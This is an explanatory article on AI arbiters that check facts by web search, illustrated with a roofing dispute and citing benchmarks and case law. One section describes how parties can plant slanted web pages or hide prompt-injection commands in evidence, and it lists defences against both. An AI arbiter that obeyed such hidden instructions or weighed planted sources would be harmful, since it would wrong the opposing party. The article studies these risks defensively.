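# Fact checking by AI arbiters that search for evidence, and the planting of sources by the parties

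## What does an AI arbiter do when it looks something up?

An AI arbiter is a language-model system that decides a dispute between parties, or drafts the decision for a human to approve. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is software that takes in text and generates text in reply. So far, in live use or in trials, AI arbiters have handled fairly small disputes, over building work, a card payment or a sentence in a newspaper. Disputes of this size tend to depend on facts, such as whether the goods arrived or what the repair would have cost. The arbiter can rely on what the parties submit, or it can check their claims itself by searching the web or a store of documents.

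Parties leave things out, some of them lie, and an arbiter that reads only their papers has limited means of noticing. Searching can help, but it frees the arbiter from the parties' accounts only if the parties did not write what it finds. Publishing a web page costs very little, and someone who expects a dispute has good reason to publish one that supports their side. A planted source is a page or document that an interested party created, altered or procured so that the arbiter would find it.

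### Three regimes of evidence

The harm a planted source can do depends first on what the arbiter may look at. Under a closed record, the arbiter considers only what the parties submitted. A named source is one that the parties or the rules choose in advance to decide a question of fact. For example, two people who bet on tomorrow's high temperature might agree beforehand whose thermometer counts. Under open retrieval, the arbiter searches the web or a document store for evidence itself.

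Suppose a builder lays a waterproof membrane on a homeowner's flat roof, which slopes at about one degree, and within a year water is coming through the ceiling. The homeowner wants the builder to pay for a new roof, but the builder blames a blocked gutter. Three facts matter: (a) whether the manufacturer approves this membrane for slopes under two degrees, (b) what replacement usually costs locally, and (c) whether the homeowner warned the builder of the leak on 3 March. If the manufacturer does not approve the membrane for such slopes, the builder chose the wrong product. The local price determines how much the builder would owe for a new roof. If the builder knew of the leak in early March and did nothing, the builder will probably have to pay for the ceiling too.

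| Fact | Closed record | Named source | Open retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Approval under two degrees | The data sheet, if a party files it | The manufacturer's current installation guide | Whichever pages rank highest for the product and its minimum slope |
| (b) Local cost of replacement | Each side's quotes | A price guide that the contract names | Roofers' websites, cost calculators, forum posts |
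| (c) Warning on 3 March | Emails, phone records, statements | A message log that the contract makes decisive | Very little that a disinterested person could have written |

The bottom right-hand cell is unusual because only the homeowner and the builder know at first hand what happened between them on 3 March. If a web search returns a page about it, one of them most likely put it there.

A language model has learned a lot about roofing, including prices, from its training text. None of the three regimes removes that knowledge, even if a rule confines the model to the file. Human arbitrators with thirty years in construction also bring prior knowledge to a case, which may not be a problem. But a vague sense of what roofs cost differs from a specific page, fetched today, that a party may have written last week.

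### Which systems use which regime

The most established AI arbiter considers only what the parties submit. It belongs to the American Arbitration Association, a large US body that administers arbitration, a private process in which the parties agree to let a neutral person settle their dispute. The association opened its AI Arbitrator on 3 November 2025 to construction cases with two parties and no hearing, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Rule R-6(c) of the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, bars both the AI and the human who signs the award from considering any argument or evidence that the parties did not submit. If neither the homeowner nor the builder files the membrane's data sheet, neither the AI nor the human may consider it.

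The claimant files a statement with exhibits and legal authority, the respondent has ten business days to answer, and the claimant may reply. The AI summarises what each side has filed, and the parties comment on the summaries. It then drafts an award with brief reasons, and a human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties do not see the draft or the AI's analysis of the key issues. So if the analysis misreads an exhibit that the summary got right, only the human arbitrator can catch the error.

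This check may be weak. Gorer, in *AI Arbitration* (2026), worries that arbitrators may become reviewers of machine output, because people who review a machine's recommendation tend to accept it even when it contains errors (automation bias). The American Arbitration Association gives arbitrators on these cases special training in reviewing AI analyses, according to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. That may well help, but Gorer's worry is more about habit than skill, and pressure to work quickly and keep costs down will encourage the habit of accepting what the machine recommends.

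According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained*, the service took only construction cases in July 2026, with other types to come. By late 2026 it also took commercial cases. Both kinds of case are limited to two parties and decided on documents alone, and both sides have to opt in. The platform accepts only claims for money and offers no binding arbitration in California, according to the association's July *Release Notes*. The roof dispute would fit, and the platform's intake form has a place for homeowner information. Filing would cost the homeowner $2,500.

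An arbiter limited to a closed record can still use retrieval. Diana Didia, the association's chief information and innovation officer, explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* that the association confines its models to defined collections of text and uses retrieval-augmented generation. This means fetching passages from a collection and giving them to the model before it writes. The interview does not name the collections. Gorer reports that past construction awards shaped the system's legal reasoning, so some of what informs a draft presumably comes from outside the parties' papers, though under R-6(c) the evidence cannot. Whether a party can plant a source depends on who can add to the collection, and members of the public cannot add pages to the association's archive as they can to the web.

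An experiment provides a second case of judging on a fixed file. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints to Kleros, a platform whose jurors are randomly chosen members of an online community. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* (Wolters Kluwer), by Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean of Kleros, describes how they and the Kleros research team gave language models 99 of those disputes, with the same instructions and decision rules that the human jurors had received. ChatGPT 5.5 found for the customer in 3 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the jurors. The team then ran the same cases through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, and 11 decisions changed, ten of them from the customer to the company.

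In one of the changed cases, a customer disputed a payment of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. The older Claude treated that as a strong sign of fraud and ruled for the customer. The newer one also found Lemon's defence weak, but ruled that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not. It rated a data breach at some third party as more likely than a failure by Lemon, though nobody had filed anything about a breach. Because the record was incomplete, the outcome depended on who bore the burden of proof, and the two versions placed that burden differently. An arbiter able to search beyond the file could at least have checked whether the payment processor had reported a breach.

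The experiment reran old cases rather than testing a live service, and the write-up does not mention whether the models had web access. Its authors work for a company whose business is panels of jurors, and they end by recommending panels of models. But the counts are simple, and the authors' interests do not easily explain the shift between versions.

Objection, a company set up to rule on disputed statements in the media, gathered its own evidence. Aron D'Souza, who had organised the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker, launched it on 15 April 2026 with backers including the investor Peter Thiel. Anyone could pay at least $2,000 to challenge a published claim. The company notified the claim's author, then gathered evidence with an AI program and human investigators, some of them formerly of the CIA or FBI, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*. It passed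 the results to a panel of AI models and published the verdict even if the author had refused to take part.

According to Objection's *How AI-Powered Judgments Work*, the panel considered only the evidence before it, so it worked from a closed record. But the company had filled that record by searching, and it also let outsiders add to it. Objection's *How It Works* invited documents, datasets, recordings and news reports, and promised that anyone could participate. The gathering stage is therefore the one that matters for a planted source, because a panel that keeps strictly to the file will still weigh any planted page in it.

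As precautions, Objection timestamped each item, linked it to its source and archived it, and let participants dispute whether an item was authentic. The timestamp and link establish what the panel saw and where it came from, but not who wrote it or why. The service did not last long enough to show how these precautions worked under attack. Parmar (2026) reported in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* that D'Souza's company took the site down in late May 2026, leaving a notice about rebuilding for "an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told Parmar that customers wanted more complex investigations and would pay more for them. The site does not seem to have relaunched.

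### From claim to verdict

Suppose the roof dispute goes to an arbiter with open retrieval. Most systems that check claims by searching follow roughly the same steps.

The model first splits the claim into sub-questions. No single document can settle "The builder used an unfit membrane and owes me a new roof", so the model asks separately what minimum slope the manufacturer approves, what a replacement costs in this town, and whether the builder heard about the leak on 3 March. Later steps rarely repair a bad split. Roofers call a roof flat even when it slopes by several degrees, so if the model asks whether the membrane suits "flat roofs", it will find plenty of pages confirming that it does and miss the manufacturer's two-degree minimum.

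For each sub-question, the model then writes search queries, usually several with different wording. These queries tend to be predictable. Anyone who has read the contract and knows what the dispute is about can guess that a query will combine the product's name with "minimum slope".

The queries go to a retriever, the component that ranks documents by their match to a query and passes the best few to the model. Older retrievers count the words that a query and a document share, and give rare words more weight. Newer ones compare meanings, after a fashion. A separate, smaller model converts each passage in the collection into a long list of numbers, often several hundred of them, and does the same to the query. Its developers have trained it so that texts about the same thing get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow. The retriever scores a passage by how nearly its arrow points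 the same way as the query's:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the query's list and d the passage's. The retriever multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of both arrows. Suppose two numbers were enough, and the query came out as (0.8, 0.6). A passage at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage at (0, 1) scores 0.6 and ranks lower. (All three arrows have length 1, so the division changes nothing.)

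This calculation does not take into account whether a passage is true. One passage might state that the manufacturer approves the membrane for slopes down to half a degree, and another that it approves nothing under two degrees. They would score almost alike because both are about this membrane's minimum slope. Public search engines also use other signals, such as how many sites link to a page, which favour established pages to some extent. A ranking of a document store by similarity alone uses no such signals.

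The model reads only the k highest-ranked documents, called the top-k. Designers keep k small, often five or ten, because every added page costs money and models can lose track of a detail in a very long input. If k is five, the page ranked sixth has no influence on the verdict, however good it is, and the arbiter judges fact (a) from five passages alone.

The model uses those passages to judge each sub-question, typically as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. In some designs, it writes new queries when the evidence is insufficient. Researchers have measured how much this process improves accuracy over a model working from memory, and the gain depends a good deal on what evidence is available.

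Finally, the system combines its answers into a verdict with reasons. It may apply a fixed rule (the homeowner wins only if the membrane lacked approval), or the model may weigh all the answers together. Errors accumulate either way. If an award is right only when all three findings are right, and each finding has an independent 90% chance of being right, the award has about a 73% chance of being right (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729). The reasons usually cite the web pages they rely on, so a human reviewer can check those pages, but the reviewer still has to work out whose pages they are.

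### Planted content and hidden instructions

A party can abuse this process in two quite different ways, and the defence against one is mostly useless against the other.

Planted content offers false or slanted evidence. The builder might publish a page that looks like an independent roofing guide and gives the membrane's minimum slope as half a degree. The builder writes it as if for any reader. If it misleads the arbiter, that is because it ranks well and seems credible, and it could also mislead a hurried human arbitrator who found it through a search engine.

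Hidden instructions are commands to the model, placed inside a document that is supposed to be evidence. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It exploits a weakness particular to language models, which receive their operator's instructions and the documents they examine as one stream of text and do not always distinguish between them. The command may be in tiny or white lettering that a person would probably miss. It contains no evidence about the roof, and a human arbitrator who noticed it would hold it against the party responsible.

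Engineers can defend against hidden instructions by stripping invisible text, marking which text is a document and which is a command, and training models to ignore instructions that appear inside a document. These measures don't stop the builder's roofing guide, which contains no instructions and conceals only who wrote it. A closed record keeps out the planted web page, but a party can still hide an instruction in its own exhibit.

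## Does search make an arbiter's findings more accurate?

Search improves accuracy when someone has already published the fact, by up to forty percentage points over the same model working from memory. Otherwise it adds very little, and it can even make findings less accurate, because a model that finds pages close to the subject tends to treat them as an answer.

### Which facts a search can reach

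The approved slope of the roofing membrane, fact (a) in the roof dispute, is public and specific. Anyone who finds the manufacturer's installation guide can read the number there. The local cost of a new roof, fact (b), is public but diffuse. No single page gives it, so the arbiter has to estimate it from roofers' advertisements, calculators that average a whole country, and forum posts from before the last price rise. The warning on 3 March, fact (c), is private. If the homeowner phoned the builder, the call left traces in their phones, a phone company's records and their memories, none of which a search engine covers.

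An arbiter can sometimes check part of a private event against public records. If the homeowner says the ceiling began to drip during a storm on 2 March, weather records will show whether there was a storm. A dry day would make the homeowner's account less credible. Heavy rain would support it slightly, but it would not show that anyone rang the builder the next morning.

Arbiters that search the web can have trouble with facts scattered across many pages, even when everything they need is online. Chainlink, a company that supplies outside data to blockchain software, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build a system that searched the web to settle 1,660 bets from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. According to Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development*, the system got 99.7% of the sports bets right but only 84.3% of the political ones. It struggled with questions such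 as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March. Each tweet is public, but journalists rarely publish a count. The percentages probably overstate the system's accuracy, because Chainlink has a commercial interest in such systems and tested only bets with over $100,000 of trading, which the press tends to cover well. Neither point explains much of the gap between sports and politics.

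### When a search finds nothing

A search for the 3 March warning will almost certainly find nothing. How much that should count against the homeowner depends on how likely the search was to find something if the warning did take place. The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

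Finding nothing is good evidence against a claim only if a search would probably have found something had the claim been true. Suppose one in 200 homeowners who phone a builder about a leak also mentions it somewhere public. The chance of finding nothing is then 0.995 if the warning happened and about 1 if it did not, so an arbiter that had thought the warning as likely as not should now put it at 49.9%. If the claim is instead that the manufacturer withdrew the membrane from sale last year, a search is more useful, because a withdrawal would leave notices and trade news, and a decent search might find one nine times in ten. Finding nothing then has a probability of 0.1 if the claim is true and about 1 if it is false, so a claim that had seemed as likely as not drops to about 9%.

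Models do not reliably distinguish the two situations. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on the same claims under two conditions. Many of the claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, two benchmarks (standard sets of test items with known answers) built on Wikipedia. About a third of those claims are labelled "not enough information" because nothing in Wikipedia settles them. In the first condition, the model could search only about fifty passages per benchmark, which the researchers had selected because each settled at least one claim. In the second, it could search all 5.4 million Wikipedia pages.

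On the 128 claims that Wikipedia settles, the model got 101 right with both the small collection and the full one. On the 65 that Wikipedia does not settle, correct answers fell from 49 with the small collection to 14 with the full one. In 48 of the 51 errors with the full collection, the model declared the claim true or false when it should have abstained. For most of those claims, the small collection had nothing on the subject, while the full one had many pages, and the model drew a conclusion from them.

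The 3 March warning is a claim of this kind. A search for it will return pages about leaking roofs and builders' duties after a complaint, perhaps even reviews of this builder, but no evidence of whether the call took place. Pavlíček and colleagues used a model with 9 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), far fewer than the leading commercial models have. A stronger model may abstain more often, but the next results suggest that larger models have trouble with the same label.

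### The same model with and without search

Many of the comparisons use AVeriTeC, a benchmark of claims that people really made, drawn from articles by professional fact-checkers. As Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, one annotator extracts the claim, and a second writes questions that would settle it, answers them from the article and the web, and gives a verdict. A third gives a verdict after seeing only the claim, the questions and the answers. If the two verdicts differ, new annotators try once more, and if they also disagree, the claim is dropped. The possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence.

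In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on AVeriTeC and five other benchmarks, first from memory and then with its own web search.

| Benchmark | Subject of the claims | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Statements that fact-checkers have examined | 53.4% | 77.0% |
| QuanTemp++ | Numbers and dates | 44.1% | 65.2% |
| ClaimPlus | Recent claims on many subjects | 51.3% | 66.9% |
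| SciFact | Scientific findings | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| Climate-FEVER | Climate | 48.6% | 45.6% |
| HealthFC | Health | 61.5% | 55.9% |
| Average | | 56.3% | 65.0% |

Search helped a lot with news and numbers and not at all with science. Wang and colleagues do not explain the losses on climate and health. Perhaps the model had already absorbed the settled science in training, and the open web added confusion. (The labels in those two sets also depend on particular documents, which a search may not return.)

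Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look false, and 61% of the claims in this part of AVeriTeC are labelled "refuted". A program that always answered "refuted" would have been more accurate than GPT-5.4 working from memory. With search, GPT-5.4 reached 77% accuracy, clearly better than that program. But Wang and colleagues also report a score that gives all four verdicts equal weight, however rare they are, and on that score GPT-5.4 with search reached only 48.5 out of 100. To score that low with 77% accuracy, it must have done badly on the two rare verdicts, "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence".

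GPT-5.4 may also have simply found the fact-checker's article. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking sites for the models that used the team's search tool, but mention no such block for GPT-5.4's built-in search. With the block in place, search raised the score of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 48.0% to 57.8% on AVeriTeC, and from 42.4% to 50.6% on average. After the team trained that model to search and check claims, it reached 75.4% on AVeriTeC with the block still in place. So a system can judge most AVeriTeC claims correctly without reading the published answer, although the training used other AVeriTeC claims and presumably taught the model something about the verdicts such claims tend to get.

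Search helps most with facts that changed after a model's training ended. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) collected 225 such facts, including footballers' new clubs, companies' new officers and new clauses in the official labels of medicines. Seven configurations of language models were asked whether statements giving either the old or the new value were accurate. From memory, the models did about as well as chance. With search, they gained between 27 and 42 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, went from 55.7% to 97.5% with its normal web search. These percentages leave out cases in which a model declined to answer, and the researchers chose the facts because memory would fail on them. The test is still relevant to cases such as a membrane whose maker revised the installation guide last spring.

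Search improves accuracy for only some models. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), search raised the scores of GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast to 83% on questions outside the models' memory, while Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku improved little or not at all. Operators therefore have to check that their particular model uses search well.

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared models working from memory, models with web search, and models that also received summaries from a curated collection. They tested the models on more than 6,000 political claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight. Standard models working from memory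 scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. The search version of GPT-4o scored 0.50 higher than the ordinary version, and the curated summaries added another 0.16. Google's Gemini models did slightly worse with search than without, and they hardly ever cited a web page.

This result is weaker evidence for curated documents over open search than the paper's title suggests. The curated collection consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, and each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of the claims, the right article was among the six summaries that the model received, so the model mostly had to copy an answer rather than find one. Web search had a milder form of the same problem, since GPT-4o cited the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The experiment shows that models can use a correct answer they are given, but in a new dispute nobody has written that answer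 yet.

### From the right page to the right finding

Walters and colleagues ran a cleaner test of curated evidence, using 50 outdated statements that each named an athlete's former club. Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of the statements when it had to find the athlete's current page among ten search results. When the researchers put the same page directly in its input, it endorsed none of them. The smaller gpt-oss-20b went from 11 errors in 47 to 1 in 50. The weakest of the three models, qwen3-8b, still made 8 errors in 49 when given the page, down from 16.

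Across all the models tested on fixed search results, 6.4% of answers based only on snippets (the two or three lines of text that a search engine shows under each result) were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. All 14 of gemma-4-31b's failures were answers based only on snippets. GPT-5.6 Luna relied on snippets alone in 53.6% of its ordinary searches. In one case, it wrongly confirmed that Alex Chriss was still PayPal's chief executive five months after he was replaced, and cited PayPal's own site without opening it.

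How much of the answer fits in a search snippet matters for the roof. Walters and colleagues found the current value in the snippets for 72% of the sports facts but for only 8% of the clauses in medicine labels, which are many pages long. An installation guide is more like a medicine label. The two-degree minimum may be in a footnote on page 14, where an arbiter that reads only the snippets would miss it.

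Writing good queries is hard too. Akhtar and colleagues report that, of 20 AVeriTeC claims, searching for the claim itself turned up complete evidence for 6, searching with questions a model wrote did so for 9, and searching with questions human annotators wrote did so for 16. The sample is small, but it suggests that in 2023, when the benchmark's builders ran those searches, models were a good deal worse than people at deciding what to look up. Current models are probably better.

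An arbiter can fail to give a definite verdict even when it has all the evidence it needs. In the easy condition of the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, the small model answered "not enough information" to 34 claims that the evidence settled, and for 33 of those the complete evidence was in its input. In about half of the 33 cases, the model itself gave no definite verdict, for example because it did not divide one stated number by another to check a percentage. In the rest, the system's safety rules overrode a definite verdict. Designs that let the model plan questions or search again used up to nine times as many model calls, with no clear benefit.

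The same team ran its simplest design twice on identical inputs, with randomness in the model's replies turned off, and the verdict changed for 20 of 293 claims. Such changes nearly cancel out in a benchmark score, but in an arbitration any one of them might decide a party's case.

### Disputed bets

Prediction markets, like arbitration but unlike benchmarks of published claims, have two sides with money at stake who disagree about the answer. On Polymarket, anyone can dispute a proposed outcome by putting up a deposit. Unresolved disputes go to UMA, a separate system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer.

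In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked whether language models would reach the same results as the voters. They found 558 disputed markets and kept the 259 with a final resolution. They gave five models the official rules and told them to search only for information available before the vote. Each model answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted.

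| Model | Agreement with the vote | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The top three are effectively tied, since only four cases separate first from third. The bottom two are both versions of GPT-4o, and oddly, the one built for searching agreed with the voters less often than the ordinary one. Wen and colleagues describe all the models as able to search but do not explain how the ordinary GPT-4o did so. If it could not, search reduced GPT-4o's agreement with the voters.

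Agreement with the vote is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because token holders can be wrong and a few large holders can sway a result. In one market, with over $200 million in trading, people bet on whether the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the voters decided this was not a suit. A model that answered "yes" would be counted as wrong, though many traders thought that answer was right. Wen and colleagues also do not report how many of the 259 votes went each way, so readers cannot tell how well a program would have done by always giving the more common answer.

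Another weakness is that the date limit was only an instruction to the model. A model that searches for a market settled months ago will easily come across a page announcing the result, which can influence its answer even if it has been told to disregard later information. For older markets, the result may also have been in its training text. Even a perfectly enforced limit would have let in Polymarket's own odds from the day before the vote, which reflect how traders expected the voters to decide. Each of these three sources could account for a fair amount of a 90% agreement rate, but none would help an arbiter with a new dispute.

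In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues asked models to predict from the rules alone which markets would end in dispute. Half the markets were disputed, and the best model was right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. They conclude that disputes come mostly from events and conflicting reports, and less from the wording of the rules.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) handled dates better. Its 1,189 questions came from KalshiBench, a set of settled bets from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange whose staff decide outcomes from sources they named in advance. Kota's program sent one query per question to a search service, removed anything published more than a day after the outcome date, and gave the same packet of up to ten sources to DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model. (The method description lists the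 OpenAI model as GPT-5 nano, but the results tables list GPT-4o.) The models could not search for themselves, so the experiment tests only how well they judge evidence they are given.

Each model was right 81% to 82% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "no". Combining the three answers, with more weight for the more confident models, raised accuracy only to 83.43%. If three models that are each right 82% of the time erred independently, a majority of them would be right about 91% of the time (0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.914). These models' errors were not independent. Llama was also wrong in 77% of the cases that DeepSeek got wrong, often because the packet lacked the one page that mattered.

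When the models instead read one another's reasoning and could revise their answers, accuracy was 76.11%. Kota attributes the lower accuracy to confident but mistaken reasoning that led other models to abandon correct answers. The thesis's own counts make this doubtful, because only 88 answers changed after the models read each other's reasoning. Of these, 45 changed for the worse and 43 for the better, a net loss of two answers out of 3,567. The models must therefore have been about six points less accurate before the debate began, possibly because Kota used separate prompts for it.

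The most useful result is that the models were much more accurate when they agreed and were confident. On 563 questions (47% of the total), all three gave the same answer with average confidence above the median, and they were right on 97.87% of these, with 12 errors. On the other 626 questions, the majority answer was right about 69% of the time. An operator could let the models settle the first group and send the second to a person. Kota chose the dividing line after seeing the results, so accuracy on the first group would probably be somewhat lower with new questions.

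In two of the failures, the models did not treat gaps in the search results as a reason to doubt their answers. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. He did, but the ten sources listed other hosts, and all three models answered "no". Another asked whether the S&P 500 share index would pass 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly noted that a forecast does not show that the index reached that level, then answered "no". Both facts are public and specific, and a second query would very likely have settled each question.

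### How far these tests resemble a private dispute

Benchmark builders need to know the right answer, so they choose claims that have one. Every AVeriTeC claim comes from an article by a professional who had already investigated it, and the builders discard claims on which their annotators cannot agree. In the 2025 test set, 4.2% of the claims are labeled "not enough evidence". Prediction markets select for public answers even more strongly, because nobody can run a market on a private fact such as whether a homeowner phoned a builder. Such facts may make up half the case in a dispute over a roof or a card payment.

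Systems perform worst on claims that lack enough evidence to support or refute them. The AVeriTeC competition gives credit only when a system has both the right verdict and adequate evidence for it. In 2025, no entrant scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims labelled "not enough evidence", and the winner scored 33.17% overall. The first competition's winner scored 63%, according to Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. The two winning scores are not comparable because the organisers then changed how they judge evidence, collected new claims, and allowed only open models running on one graphics card for about a minute per claim.

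Numerical claims are the closest match in fact-checking benchmarks to a diffuse fact like the local price of a roof. On QuanTemp++, GPT-5.4 got 65% of them right with search and 44% without it. Entrants in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition scored an average of 0.16 on numerical claims, compared with 0.30 on claims about events. Even these numerical claims are easier to check than the price of a roof, since most concern a figure that an official body has published.

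The results carry over best to public, specific facts. Asking whether a manufacturer approves a membrane for a given slope is much like asking whether a medicine's label contains a certain warning, so Luna's 97.5% is a fair guide to how well a current model can answer such questions. The figure is probably somewhat high for the roof, because far more pages mention PayPal's chief executive than a niche roofing product, and because Walters and colleagues made sure that the correct page was always among the ten in the runs with fixed search results.

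The mix of true and false claims also differs. In the 2025 AVeriTeC test set 72% of the claims are false, and Akhtar and colleagues point out that systems score better by leaning towards "refuted". In an arbitration the claimant makes most of the assertions, so an arbiter with that bias would favour respondents. The models in Kota's experiment had the same bias whenever the evidence was thin. A developer who picks a model by its benchmark score could unknowingly build that bias into the arbiter, which would put the homeowner at a disadvantage.

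## Should an arbiter look beyond what the parties submit?

Searching makes an arbiter more accurate about public, specific facts, which is a good reason to allow it. But a tribunal also has to treat the parties fairly, and American lawyers have long distrusted judges who research facts themselves. Roughly, a judge in the United States may look up what nobody could sensibly dispute and must leave the rest to the parties. Guidance for arbitrators who use AI is somewhat looser: they may rely on what they find if they show it to the parties first.

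### The case for a closed record

Suppose the arbiter in the roof dispute searches for the membrane and finds a forum post in which a roofer complains that it leaks on shallow slopes. The homeowner never mentioned this post. The builder might have a good answer, perhaps that the roofer used an older version of the product, but can give it only after seeing the post. Under a closed record, each side can see and reply to everything the other has filed.

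An arbiter that relies on the post also becomes a kind of witness, vouching that the post is genuine and that the roofer was writing about this membrane. The builder could question an ordinary witness about both points, but cannot cross-examine the arbiter, and the arbiter would rule on any objection to its own research. Even the choice of what to search for can favour one side. McKoski, a retired Illinois judge, points out in *Opinion warns against judges doing online research on facts related to cases* that any fact a judge introduces will help or hurt somebody, so the judge may look partial.

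A closed record also fixes the evidence behind the decision, so the human who signs the award, or a court that reviews it later, can read the same file the arbiter read. Search results change from day to day, and the owner of a website can edit it after the award. Liou and Tran (2019), in *Internet (Re)Search by Judges, Jurors, and Lawyers*, quote a federal judge who in 1999 called the web "one large catalyst for rumor, innuendo, and misinformation" and complained that anyone could put anything on it and that hackers could alter any site. Judges and lawyers now cite websites routinely, but anyone can still publish one.

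### The case for checking

Parties submit what helps them. A builder who knows that the installation guide requires a slope of at least two degrees will probably not file it, so the arbiter depends on the homeowner to do so. That works well enough if the homeowner has a competent lawyer. But a homeowner who has never heard of minimum slopes will not think to look for one, and an arbiter confined to the parties' submissions will then decide the case as if the guide did not exist. That error is hard to justify when the arbiter could have downloaded the guide in seconds.

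This problem is worse when one side has more money. The builder may have an insurer and an expert, while the homeowner has some photographs of a wet ceiling. A closed record gives both sides the same right to file evidence, but that right is more useful to the side that can pay for evidence. The right to reply has the same weakness, since someone who knows nothing about roofing may not know how to answer an expert's report.

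Deciding only on what the parties submit also favors one side. When those submissions leave a question open, as in the dispute over the $60 card payment, the party with the burden of proof loses, even if a search would have answered the question.

### *Rowe v. Gibson*

Three federal appeals judges argued about this question in 2015, in a case brought by Jeffrey Rowe, a prisoner in Indiana. Rowe had reflux disease, in which stomach acid flows back up into the gullet. Prison doctors had prescribed 150 mg of Zantac, which reduces stomach acid, twice a day. From January 2011, the prison let Rowe have his free pills only when a nurse brought them, at 9:30 a.m. and 9:30 p.m., but it served meals at 4 a.m. and 4 p.m. Rowe sued, saying that he was in pain for hours after eating.

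The only expert evidence on timing came from William Wolfe, a prison doctor whom Rowe was suing. Wolfe swore that the time of day did not matter because each pill worked for twelve hours. Rowe had no lawyer. He asked the trial judge to appoint a lawyer and a medical expert, but the judge refused both requests and ruled against him without a trial.

Posner (2015) wrote the appeal court's opinion in *Rowe v. Gibson*, which reversed most of that ruling. He had looked at the manufacturer's website, which advised taking the pill 30 to 60 minutes before eating to prevent symptoms. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, gave the same advice on its site. A standard drug reference reported that a 150 mg dose suppressed 79% of the acid that food triggers, for up to three hours. Rowe was getting his pill six and a half hours before his meal.

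Posner agreed that judges should normally leave contested facts to the parties. But he placed medical advice from highly reputable sites between contested and indisputable facts, and said he was using it only to show that the dispute was real and needed a trial. The prison staff could still rebut it when the case returned to the trial court. He also argued that adversarial procedure works best when the two sides are roughly equal, and in this case a prisoner without a lawyer faced a private law firm and the state attorney general.

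Judge David Hamilton dissented on this claim. He thought the majority had invented a new category of evidence that no party had tested and that was not beyond dispute. He noted that appeal courts reverse trial judges who decide cases on their own research, and that a trial will probably have to start again if jurors do research. He asked how much research is enough, how reliable its results must be, and when a trial judge is supposed to find the time. He also thought that such research turns a court into an advocate for one side.

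Time matters much less for an AI arbiter, which can run twenty searches in the time a judge needs for one. Another of Hamilton's objections matters more. He wrote that parties would have to anticipate what the judge might find and prepare a response. He was worried about the expense, but a party that can guess what the arbiter will search for can also publish a page for it to find.

Hamilton then read the websites himself and disagreed with Posner about what they meant. For adults with reflux disease, the Mayo Clinic advised 150 mg twice a day and did not mention meals. This is close to what Wolfe had sworn. The advice to take the pill before eating appeared to be for people treating themselves, who were supposed to stop after two weeks unless a doctor directed otherwise. Posner replied that Rowe's doctors had directed otherwise. Neither judge was qualified to settle this, and Posner urged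 the trial judge to consider appointing a neutral expert. Hamilton agreed that an expert might help, but doubted that enough would volunteer for all the prisoners who need one.

Judge Ilana Rovner, who cast the second vote for reversal, thought the research was unnecessary. Rowe had sworn that he was in pain and Wolfe had sworn that the timing made no difference, and Rovner thought that conflict was enough to require a trial. Posner also wrote that the websites had not created the dispute, but Hamilton did not believe him, because so much of the opinion was about the websites.

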